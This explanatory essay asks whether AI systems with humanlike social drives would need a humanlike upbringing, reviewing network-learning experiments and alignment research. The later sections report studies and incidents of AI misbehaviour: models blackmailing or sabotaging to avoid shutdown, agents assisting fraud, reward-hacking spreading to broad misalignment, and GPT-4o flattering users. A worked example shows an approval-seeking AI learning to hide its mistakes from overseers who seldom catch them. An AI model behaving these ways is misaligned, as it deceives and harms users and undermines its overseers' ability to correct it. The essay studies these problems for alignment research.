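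The German had nevertheless left traces, mostly in the first four of the twelve layers that process sound. When the researchers reintroduced German, the model reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than the French-only model. It also needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than a model that had started with English, so early exposure to just any language doesn't explain the advantage. Replacing its lowest layers with those of a French-only model removed much of the advantage. The Korean adoptees similarly relearned Korean consonants faster than their classmates.

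The learning rate did not fall late in training, so a built-in loss of plasticity can't explain the traces. Plantinga and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume learning causes such effects unless they can show that maturation adds something. That is reasonable for the persistence of early memories. The experiment shows that early experience has a lasting effect, but it doesn't establish a sensitive period because the lost language always came first. The same amount of German might have left just as strong a trace if learned later.

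### Why pictures and languages gave different results

| Network | Early input | Later input | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Blurred pictures | Sharp pictures | More errors if the blur lasted too long |
| Two-pathway network | One pathway blocked | Both open | The blocked pathway contributes little |
| Text models | German or Finnish | English | No disadvantage in English compared with learning both together |
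| Speech-recognition models | German | French | Normal French, faster relearning of German |

The type of early input probably accounts for much of the difference. Blur removes information that the classifier will need later, so the classifier learns to work without it. Learning German first doesn't deprive a learner of English in this way, since both languages have words, phrases and ways of marking who did what. In this respect German is more like an upside-down picture, which keeps the fine detail and does no lasting harm. Constantinescu and colleagues even tried the programming language Java as a first language, and it helped English grammar scores more than most human languages did.

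The experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues therefore does not address the best human evidence for a critical period, which comes from deaf people who have no accessible language until adolescence. An equivalent test would have to delay a model's first language. They left this out because it would require training the model on something other than language first.

Network capacity may also matter. Older simulations in which early learning became entrenched used tiny networks, and Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that modern models have enough capacity to learn a second language without interfering with the first. The tasks also differ, since a classifier sorts pictures into a few categories while a language model predicts text. No experiment has varied all these factors separately, so the explanation based on type of input is plausible but unproven.

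### Loss of plasticity after long training

Networks can also become worse at learning simply from training for a very long time. Engineers call this *loss of plasticity*, and it differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it had already learned. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) also distinguishes it from the competition between pathways, which depends on a defect the experimenters introduce in one half of the network.

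In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained GPT-style models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy. The models had from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting their vocabulary tables.

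All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, but a model with 83 million parameters only after the seventh. Larger models first got better at learning Vietnamese, by more than 1.5 per cent in the largest, before the trend reversed. The researchers restarted the learning rate for every language, so the decline seems to come from the weights themselves. It also occurred without sudden changes of language, when the languages were mixed throughout.

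Too little first-language training may be another reason why the bilingual models showed no loss. Seven cycles amount to 280 billion tokens, while the longest first-language training in the earlier experiment was 48 passes through 600 million tokens, or 28.8 billion. The comparison is rough, because one experiment repeated its text and the other mostly used new text. But a decline that comes sooner in small models than in large ones is a poor match for a childhood window. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect even large models to lose plasticity eventually, though they have not identified the cause, and their largest model was far smaller than today's leading systems.

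### Training on what a child hears and sees

Most language models are trained on far more words than any child hears. BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits training data to 10 million or 100 million words. Its main grammar test presents pairs of sentences, one correct and one not, and counts how often the model assigns the higher probability to the correct one.

The winning models' training is less childlike than the word limits suggest. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that child-directed speech made up about 10 per cent of the training data for the second competition's winner. The third competition's winner in the 10-million-word track used none. Models may also train on the same text up to ten times, so a limit of 100 million words allows a billion words of training, whereas a child hears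 each sentence once. Bazin and colleagues conclude that models trained on realistic text generally do worse than people on grammar tests, and that childlike text has mixed effects on their scores.

Children hear simpler sentences first, so many entrants to the BabyLM Challenge have sorted their training text from simple to complex. This hasn't helped consistently. Orders based on the model's own progress have larger effects, but may not resemble anything a child experiences. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), changing the model's design and training objective worked better than changing the order of the text.

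In one experiment, training on conversation didn't help with grammar either. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a model trained on dialogue and then adjusted with rewards for its replies. The best version scored 56.36 per cent on the grammar test, where guessing gives 50 and the competition's standard model scored 72.16, but it was better than the standard model at tracking objects in a story. On almost all the other tests, the adjusted versions did worse than the other entries in the competition's interaction track. Bazin and colleagues describe this track as one in which a smaller model learns by interacting with a larger one.

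Video recorded from a child's viewpoint is closer to an infant's experience. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of footage from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned which words tended to accompany which scenes. When it was then given a word and four pictures, it chose the matching picture about 62 per cent of the time. This is evidence that a network can learn some word meanings from one child's surroundings by simple association. But the child had chosen where to look, and the adults in the recording were responding to the child. The network was trained on a record of those exchanges and took no part in them, much like the American infants who watched Mandarin on video.

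None of these networks starts with a preference for faces, a need for comfort or any other innate social drive. In the BabyLM experiments, "interaction" means feedback from another program, and a model has no built-in reason to be upset when that program stops responding. Whether the networks succeed or fail, their results therefore don't show that contingent responses are unimportant to infants or that a caregiver is unnecessary. Researchers can use the networks to test general claims about learning, such as whether acquiring grammar requires a built-in timetable, but not whether developing affection or concern for others requires a particular kind of childhood.

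## The case that humanlike drives in an AI need humanlike experience

Some AI safety researchers would like to build an AI that does start with social drives, because people's built-in reactions to one another seem to be part of the reason most people come to care about others. The research on expected input suggests a problem with this plan:

1. Human values come from innate drives together with what a person learns.
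2. Evolution shaped those drives to work with inputs that nearly every child receives.
3. An AI with copies of the drives would not normally receive those inputs.
4. Nobody can therefore predict the AI's values just by looking at people with the same drives.

The conclusion is only that the human example is a poor reason to expect the AI to be kind, not that the AI would be cruel.

### Instincts plus life experience

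Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has done the most to develop the plan. He works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and particularly on a future kind that would learn the way he thinks the brain does. The magazine Asterisk describes his theory as dividing the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, can do little at birth and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed, and its rewards determine what the rest of the brain learns.

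Byrnes proposes to identify the steering circuits that produce human compassion and moral feeling, and then install edited versions of them in an AGI, probably without the circuits that produce spite. In his summary, the right social instincts plus the right life experience lead to an AGI with prosocial goals.

Byrnes distinguishes two arguments that an AGI with humanlike drives would be safe. The easy one is that the AGI falls inside the human distribution in every respect, so whatever is true of people is true of it. The hard one requires a theory of how instincts and experience combine to form moral intuitions, which designers could use to predict the result of a new combination. Byrnes thinks only the hard argument will be available, because an AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, researchers will probably copy the circuits behind the drives imperfectly,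 and the AGI could have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain can hold. He also thinks most of the theory that the hard argument needs doesn't exist yet. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he adds that human instincts have always operated at human speed and within a human culture, so the same drives may not produce the same behaviour in an AGI.

### Upbringing without the machinery

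Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that raising an AI in a loving family, as people new to the subject often suggest, would not work without machinery like that which evolution built into children. Kind parenting affects children only through that machinery. He called the mistake the detached lever fallacy, after a television episode he had heard of in which a starship captain takes the lever that makes an alien ship dematerialize and uses it successfully on his own ship. In reality the lever would do nothing without the machinery it controlled.

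He drew on a point from evolutionary biology: an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows it, because it must also detect cold and link it to hair growth. Likewise, a child who becomes kind in response to kindness is more complicated than a creature that is kind however it is treated. An AI built to maximize the number of paperclips would still have that goal after being raised kindly.

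The economist Robin Hanson asked whether a grown AI would at least depend on how people raised it. Yudkowsky agreed that it would, but only in the ways its programmers had made it depend. That answer fits the evidence from dogs and wolves. His further claim that programmers would have to write each humanlike response explicitly looks weaker now, since networks learn a great deal that nobody wrote into them. But what a network learns from an experience still depends on its design and training objective.

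Yudkowsky criticized the idea of giving an AI an upbringing without the drives that respond to it, whereas the argument about expected input concerns an AI that has the drives but lacks the upbringing. In 2017, Jilk and colleagues proposed installing basic social drives in an AGI modelled on the brain and then raising it among people, which would avoid both problems. They thought the drives might be essential to its intelligence as well as to its friendliness.

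One of the paper's co-authors has since decided that this is not enough. He thinks developers will probably fail to copy the social instincts. He also argues that people with intact instincts behave well only within a particular kind of society, which an AGI wouldn't share. Ordinary people have taken part in slavery and genocide, partly to avoid conflict with their peers. His point about society counts against the easy safety argument even if an AGI were humanlike in every way.

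### A drive for approval

Byrnes focuses mostly on two drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend thinks well of you. He doesn't want to install sympathy alone, because a powerful AI that cared only about how people felt might keep everyone permanently drugged. Approval should counteract this by leading the AI to respect people's preferences and take pride in following their norms.

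How well that works depends on what people approve of. Suppose an AI gains 1 point of reward whenever the person it is talking to shows approval. When it makes a mistake, it can admit it or hide it. Admitting it takes extra work, which lowers its reward by 0.1 points. The table shows the AI's average reward for each choice, depending on who is giving the approval.

| How the person reacts | Admitting | Hiding | What pays |
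|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of 80% of admissions and 20% of cover-ups | 0.7 | 0.2 | Admitting |
| Approves half the time, whatever the AI does | 0.4 | 0.5 | Hiding |
| Approves of 80% of admissions, but notices only 10% of cover-ups | 0.7 | 0.83 | Hiding |

In the top row, approval depends on conduct, and the AI learns to admit its mistakes. In the middle row, approval is unrelated to conduct, so the AI learns not to admit them, because that takes slightly less effort. The AI has the same drive in both cases, and if it began by admitting half its mistakes, it would at first get the same amount of approval from either person. It learns opposite habits because only one person's reactions depend on what it did.

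The bottom row assumes that the person approves of 90 per cent of answers that look faultless and 20 per cent of the cover-ups they notice. If they notice 10 per cent of cover-ups, hiding a mistake wins approval with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.83. Approval here depends on how the conduct looks to the person. They would have to notice about 29 per cent of the cover-ups for honesty to earn more approval. A parent can usually outwit a small child, but an AI that has become more capable than its teachers may rarely get caught.

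Byrnes points out that if an AI wants one particular person's approval, every success it learns from will involve that person expressing approval, but not every success will involve honesty. He expects the AI to learn to seem honest more easily than it learns to be honest.

The table leaves out pride, though. People care how absent friends or even cartoon characters would judge them, and some stand up for a principle even when they expect only scorn. Byrnes thinks motives like these could survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up correctly. His preferred route starts from a nonsocial drive. Someone who loves the taste of wine tends to admire other enthusiasts and then to take pride in being one. In the same way, an AI that disliked being confused might come to admire clear thinkers, and so take pride in being honest and clear itself. If this works, some good values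 would depend less on how well people give approval. Byrnes admits that the mechanism sounds convoluted and that he is unsure of the details.

### Drives and learning

The general claim that values come from drives and learning together is hard to dispute, but Byrnes's specific version is less secure. Asterisk calls his theory "far from validated in its details", but cites several findings that fit it. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most of the detailed instructions from evolution were there. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company.

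There is less evidence that the desire for approval in particular is innate. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes observes that children crave admiration very early, that the desire seems to exist in every culture, and that some psychopaths apparently lack it. He also says he would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. But approval comes with food, comfort and help from the first weeks of life, so a child might learn to value it because of them and continue to value it as an adult. The argument requires some innate social drives, but the desire for approval doesn't have to be one of them.

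The argument also applies only to an AI that has such drives. Developers don't train today's language models with anything like a steering subsystem. *Asterisk*'s article accepts that if large enough language models can reach general intelligence anyway, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

### Whether the drives presume a childhood

An innate circuit can't contain the idea of a colleague's low opinion, because people learn what colleagues and opinions are. Byrnes therefore thinks that innate circuits must connect to learned ideas through simple cues, such as faces and voices. He sketches how this might work in goslings, which imprint between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. One circuit detects anything roughly like a mother, and a second memorizes whatever set off the first. When the period ends, the memory stops changing. The detector is so crude that goslings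 will follow boots and boxes, but in nature the nearest candidate is almost always their mother.

Byrnes says he hasn't read deeply about imprinting, so his circuit is only an illustration, but it shows why a drive might depend on an animal's surroundings. Evolution could rely on a simple detector because the mother was always there, much as it could leave the fine wiring of the eyes to experience. Someone who copied the detector into an AI without supplying a mother would reproduce the drive faithfully, but the AI would follow boxes.

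But the direct evidence is weakest for the capacities that matter most to this plan. Researchers have good evidence that attachment depends on the care that infants normally receive, weak evidence that concern for others does, and no evidence that the readiness to learn norms does. Humanlike drives may also develop with less than a full human childhood, since a few hours of play were enough for field-raised puppies to accept handling, and Harlow's isolated monkeys largely recovered with the right companions.

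### Whether an AI would miss the expected inputs

Jilk and colleagues' plan shows that the third premise describes a default, since developers could deliberately give an AI some of these inputs. But they would have an incentive not to, because it could slow training. Byrnes guesses that software modelled on the brain might run a thousand times faster than a person thinks, so 20 years of experience would take about a week. Adding 5,000 hours of conversation at human speed would take about 30 weeks. Several copies could shorten this by talking to different people at once and pooling what they learned, but a company that believed, rightly or wrongly, that conversation was unnecessary would still finish sooner.

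### Whether the human case stops being evidence

Even if the first three premises hold, the human case still provides some evidence. Byrnes's easy argument requires an AGI to be humanlike in every respect, but few inferences from one case to another meet that standard. For example, researchers can predict that deaf children of signing parents will acquire language normally without speech, because they know which feature of the input matters. If they also knew which features matter for affection and conscience, an AI's differences from people would matter less.

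The position paper *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that expectations about AGI safety should draw much more on what is known about animals and people. This is compatible with a cautious version of the conclusion. Studies of people can suggest which experiences a drive relies on, even though an AI with that drive may not turn out like a person.

### Childhood or the adult world

In January 2026 Byrnes revised his account of life experience to give childhood a smaller role. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release, and its designers can't control the world it would learn from. He compares the designers to parents whose children behave as taught until they move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. As a starting point, he suggests mostly ignoring the childhood environment and expecting the AGI's lasting behaviour to come from its reward function and the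 world it lives in.

He then gives several reasons why childhood still matters:

- People who grow up in very different cultures and religions end up with systematically different ideas of a good life, and extreme neglect does obvious harm.
- Later experience needs time to correct an early lesson, and an AGI may take irreversible actions quickly.
- An AGI may be able to rewrite itself more easily than a person can, and so make permanent whatever it wanted early on.
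- Its childhood could be much stranger than any human one.

The revision mostly leaves the argument intact but changes which experiences count. If adult surroundings shape values, then human drives rely on inputs from adult life, such as neighbours of roughly equal power who notice bad behaviour and can respond to it. A very powerful AGI might lack these inputs however well people had raised it.

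The Bucharest trial doesn't establish how much the early years matter compared with later ones. Byrnes starts by assuming that later learning can overwrite most early learning. That assumption needs separate evidence for each capacity, and it seems to be false for complex grammar.

### Specifying values directly

An engineer may be able to specify directly what evolution left to experience. An animal's brain has to learn the distance between its eyes, but a robot's builder can measure the distance between its cameras and enter the number. Yudkowsky similarly said that unconditional kindness should be easier to program than kindness that depends on a good upbringing.

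Byrnes's own plan includes several shortcuts of this kind. Programmers might be able to choose whom an AI admires, which parents can't do for a teenager. They could also set the AI to treat everyone as a friend, so that it never has the reactions people have to enemies. Or they could let it learn about emotions by watching people, find the resulting concepts inside the network, and connect rewards to them.

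This works best where the designer knows exactly what the environment used to supply. A designer can specify the distance between two cameras with one number, but nobody has written down what a child learns about honesty from years of other people's reactions. Deleting a drive can also have side effects. Byrnes suspects that people react to others' feelings partly by briefly simulating them, so an AI that could never feel spite might misread spiteful people.

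Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested in 2025 that AI should have something like maternal instincts. Deaf turkey hens and some monkeys raised alone attack their own young, so these instincts also depend on cues and experience in animals. An AI would also need to recognize whom to protect. Byrnes worries that an AI with a copied social drive could fail to care about some people, or could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He doubts that love for humanity needs its own mechanism, because he thinks the engineering would be much the same as for sympathy and approval.

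### Keeping plasticity open

If an AI has missed some early experience, its designers might leave it able to learn and supply the experience later. They have more control over its ability to learn than parents have over a child's, since restarting a network's learning rate can restore much of its ability to recover from training on blurred pictures.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes a dilemma that makes this less attractive for values. Suppose a system keeps labelling the AI's actions as honest or dishonest, and the AI keeps adjusting its desires to fit the labels. New technology will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant, and the AI will follow the labels. If the designers stop the updates instead, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what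 they did. Byrnes leans towards continued updating, partly because human societies already live with the risk it brings.

If an AI keeps updating, later experience can also undo its good habits. An AI that learned to admit its mistakes from someone who noticed them could learn to hide them after a few months with people who didn't notice them.

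## Whether text, video and interactive training can supply that experience

Developers already give language models a great deal of second-hand human experience. In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it about how people treat one another. In post-training, developers adjust the model's behaviour with example conversations and rewards. Today's language models go through both stages without innate social drives. The kind of learner Byrnes proposes would have such drives, and might need something different from its training.

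A story about a mother comforting her child can teach a language model what people say and do to comfort someone. A learner with a need for comfort could learn the same facts from the story, but reading it wouldn't comfort the learner. If the learner's drives respond to simple cues such as faces and voices, as Byrnes suggests, text might not activate them, while video might.

### Four kinds of training and a childhood

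| Input | Ordinary childhood | Text | Video | Simulated society | Live interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of social life | One community, in detail | Very wide, but only what people write down | Wide, with faces and tone of voice | Whatever the designers include | Whatever the partners bring to it |
| Contingent response | Constant | None | None | Yes, from programs | Yes, from people |
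| Timing and order | Partly set by the child's growth | Designers choose | Designers choose | Designers choose | Designers choose, but at human speed |
| Lasting relationships | Years with the same few people | Described | Shown | Possible, with programs that remember | Possible, but slow |
| Dependence on others | Total at first | None | None | Only if designers add it | Usually none |
| Consequences for the learner | Comfort, exclusion, lost friends | None from the people described | None from the people shown | Rewards and simulated losses | Praise, complaints and rewards |

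A language model gets feedback during pretraining, since every wrong prediction changes its weights. But that feedback depends on what somebody once wrote, not on how anyone reacted to the model. For example, a text can describe a friend's disappointment after a lie in great detail, but the friend is reacting to someone other than the model.

### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Because developers control what a model is trained on, researchers can test whether text alone changes how it behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text each. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced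 high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents included news articles, lectures and science fiction.

The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions. The harmful action would usually help an AI pursue its own goals, for instance by avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of harmful choices before any post-training.

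| What the model read | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so scores of 45 and 51 show little preference. The fall to 9 per cent is much clearer. But the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents for each question in that column, so the model may partly have been repeating what it had read. The fall from 40 to 6 per cent is better evidence because none of the documents used those questions.

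The benefit persisted after post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, so models don't simply copy the characters in their training text.

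OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports weaker results from training a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini, on the same documents. One version was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, one on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and one on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. On the original study's questions, the versions still differed in the expected order, though by less. In more realistic conversations, both versions trained on the documents behaved as well as or better than the version trained without them. When the models carried out tasks on their own as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

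OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the issues more salient to the model. That would also fit the odd result with badly behaved AIs in the earlier study. Either way, asking a model questions about a fictional AI is a poor substitute for testing how the model acts.

### Moral lessons in pretraining

Other researchers have changed the training text that deals with harm in general. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares its method to raising children, who first learn in supervised places and meet subjects such as violence where adults can explain them. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of text, gave them standard safety training, and then trained them on mathematics problems. Even harmless later training of this kind can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so they measured how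 often each model still complied with such requests.

| Text used in pretraining | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus riskier text rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| The above, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The above, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Adding a warning tag to harmful passages during pretraining, and steering the model away from output associated with the tag, reduced the rate to 8.4 per cent.

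Removing everything unpleasant made the model slightly worse, perhaps because it had no examples of how to handle a harmful request. In Maini and colleagues' own figures, moral lessons lowered the rate by 5.1 percentage points, refusals by 8.5 and rewritten text by 10.2, although they say that the lessons brought the largest gain. The test measures refusal, which is a small part of what parents hope to teach.

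The comparison with childhood suggests that order should matter, but this experiment used the safety material from the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added the material either immediately or after the first 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining, which used only safe text. The later starts produced the safest models before any further training when text was generated in the ordinary way, but starting immediately worked best when generation used the warning tags. A later start also meant less safety material in total, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of amount.

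Tice and colleagues found that stories about well-behaved AIs worked almost as well when a model read them only near the end of training. After post-training, a model that had read them throughout chose the harmful action 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for a model that had read about a tenth as many, all in the final 1 per cent of its training. This gives no sign of an early sensitive period. However, both models had read about human social life from the beginning, so the experiment doesn't test whether social experience in general can come late.

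*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that safety pretraining survives later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) better than safety post-training does, but leaves the model less useful. The paper points out that safety pretraining uses a much larger and richer set of material. Its durability may therefore come as much from the amount of material as from starting early.

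### Giving reasons as well as examples

How a lesson explains good behaviour also seems to matter. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied the Claude models made by the AI company Anthropic. In some tests, a model working inside a fictional company could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to protect itself or achieve its goal.

The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also discussed its values and reasons lowered it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user had the ethical problem and the AI gave thoughtful advice, produced the same improvement. Apparently, helping with other people's dilemmas taught the model something it could apply to its own conduct.

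Training on documents that contained no conversation also helped. Material about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. *Model spec midtraining* describes models that received identical fine-tuning but generalized to different values, depending on how the documents they had trained on earlier explained the behaviour. Anthropic reports that combining such documents with fine-tuning worked better than fine-tuning alone at every amount tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

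These results fit the idea that explaining a rule helps a learner apply it in new situations. They don't show that the explanation gives a model a reason to care about the rule, as it might for a child. The better examples also differed in general quality, and rewriting the answers in the advice conversations to fit Anthropic's principles made a large difference.

### Stating a norm and acting on it

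Current models are the best evidence that moral competence doesn't require a childhood. They can answer many everyday moral questions much as people do, and give sensible reasons, though nobody comforted or scolded them. Much of this knowledge seems to come from ordinary training. Even the OpenAI model without safety training or extra documents chose the acceptable action far more often than the small models in the original study.

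People who grew up among other people wrote the text that models are trained on, so a model may be able to learn from the results of their childhoods without having one. This is a serious objection to any claim that a machine must grow up among people to understand right and wrong. But a child also has to act on what it knows, and the evidence about models' conduct is less encouraging than the evidence about their understanding.

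In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about clerks who followed a charter that shared out the work by rules that ignored cost. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

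Replacing just 164 of those decisions with ones that put money first cut this to 13 per cent. Yet the model recited the charter, and claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit, about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning (training by reward), a model sometimes quoted the charter while reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

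The documents were also a poor way to teach rules that the later examples never used. Even when all the fine-tuning favoured the charter, one model followed such rules 53 per cent of the time with the documents and 19 per cent without them. A smaller model improved only from 26 to 37 per cent. The benefit shrank further when the documents described the rules without showing clerks applying them.

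*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar gap between what models say and how they behave after further training. Models that cheat to earn rewards in training can start to misbehave in other ways. To try to prevent this, the researchers gave models documents that presented such cheating as acceptable. The models described cheating favourably but still became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat. The documents worked better for creating new associations than for replacing existing ones.

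More capable models can fail too. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and mislabelling data while acting as agents, even though such models can readily explain why fraud is wrong. Case studies show that misconduct can happen, but not how common it is.

People raised in loving families also break norms they endorse, so the gap between words and conduct doesn't prove that a model lacks a childhood. In the trading experiment, a model trained to value profit was fragile too, and a few contrary examples cut its preference for the cheapest crew from 92 to 46 per cent. A small amount of later training seems to have been enough to redirect behaviour there, whether the original motive was fairness or money.

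The objection from current models therefore holds for moral knowledge but doesn't settle the question of conduct. It applies even less to a learner with social drives, because its conduct would depend on what it has come to want as well as what it knows.

### Watching people or taking part

Byrnes thinks an AI with social drives might learn most of what it needs by watching people, and a little more from interaction at the end. He expects raising such an AI in a loving family would probably work, but doubts that it is necessary or practical. He draws on Lancy's evidence that most societies rely much less on explicit teaching than schooled societies do. Watching can also be active, because a watcher can choose what to attend to, predict what people will do next and practise it later.

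This would let developers use video, which they can play at high speed. They could also mark which characters the AI should admire.

Evidence from humans is mixed on whether text, video and interactive training can supply this experience. Tseltal babies learn words although few people speak to them directly, but the people around them still feed, carry and respond to them, so they do more than watch. In Kuhl's research, American infants learned Mandarin consonants from live speakers but not from video. Deaf adults who relied on homesign had watched other people for decades and still had trouble understanding false beliefs. An AI that already understood language could follow what people in a video were saying, so it might not have the same trouble.

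Byrnes's case for watching also depends on how long live conversation would take. At the thousandfold speed-up he imagines, 20 years of experience would take about a week, but 1,000 hours of non-stop live conversation would still take six weeks. Conversation would account for about 85 per cent of the total time, and developers may need to repeat the process several times. If the speed-up were only tenfold, the 20 years would take two years and the conversation would add about 6 per cent. Byrnes's concern is therefore serious only if brain-like AI runs much faster than the human brain.

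Splitting the conversation among several copies of the AI saves time but changes the experience. Ten copies could finish the 1,000 hours in about four days, but each would have known one person for 100 hours instead of 1,000. A thousand copies could finish in an hour, which is too short for a friendship to form.

A learner's speed may also affect how well it learns from contingent responses. Infants learn from responses that soon follow their actions. If a person takes one second to reply, a learner running a thousand times faster has nearly 17 minutes to think about other things, and it might have trouble connecting the reply with its own action. Developers could pause the learner until each reply arrives, but training would take longer.

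### When users rewarded flattery

Live feedback can also teach a model the wrong behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

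The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings could favour agreeable answers. The company did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so they may have been only part of the cause.

The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and released it anyway. In an earlier post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

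The users' ratings were contingent responses, because they depended on what the model had just written, but they reflected whether an answer pleased someone at the time. A friend who encourages you to quit your job in a rage may hear about the consequences for months and can learn from them, while a user who gives the same advice a thumbs-up may never report the result. GPT-4o didn't need an innate desire for approval to learn flattery, because its training rewarded flattery. A learner that did want approval could learn the same habit, unless the people it cared about also noticed the later harm.

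### Practice in simulated settings

Simulations could supply consequences without taking up human time. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used rewards to train models on realistic scenarios designed to encourage beneficial traits. They report improvements across dozens of tests, including some in areas outside the training, and say the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

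Simulated practice can also have narrow effects. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a near-zero blackmail rate in tests after training on artificial dilemmas much like them. In situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never had that training. A model's good behavior in familiar tests may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere.

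Training scenarios usually lack the continuing relationships of a society. A child who cheats at a game has to play with the same children the next day, while a model starts most scenarios with someone new. Developers could build characters who remember, gossip and refuse to cooperate with a cheat, and run them at the learner's speed. But if language models played those characters, their reactions would be based on text about people, including its mistakes, and a capable learner might find ways to exploit those mistakes.

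An AI with drives that grew up among simulated people might become attached to them without extending its concern to real ones, much as a gosling can imprint on a box. Its designers would have to test directly whether it also cared about real people.

### What designers can supply

Knowledge of social life seems to be the easiest input to supply. Text describes more families, friendships and quarrels than anyone could witness, and video adds much of what people don't write down. Both kinds of AI can use this knowledge, since even an AI that wants approval has to learn what people approve of. Designers can also control the order in which an AI receives it, but they don't yet know which order is best.

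Designers can also provide contingent responses in large numbers. It is much harder to provide people who notice hidden faults and stay long enough to see the consequences. Long relationships would allow this, but none of these experiments gave a model months with the same person, so there is no evidence yet on how much such relationships would improve its conduct.

Dependence on others may be the hardest input to copy, and the riskiest. A baby needs its caregivers to survive, and an adult still needs the goodwill of neighbours. Designers could make an AI need people's help and fear losing it, but that fear could worsen behaviour already seen in some of Anthropic's tests, where models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. An AI that became much more capable than people might also stop needing their help.

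An artificial learner can probably do without some parts of childhood. A system without a body doesn't need to be fed milk or carried to survive, and formal lessons aren't essential even for children. A language model doesn't seem to need stories about good conduct from the start of its training. But a learner with copied drives might need certain experiences early, particularly if its designers also copied a mechanism like imprinting.
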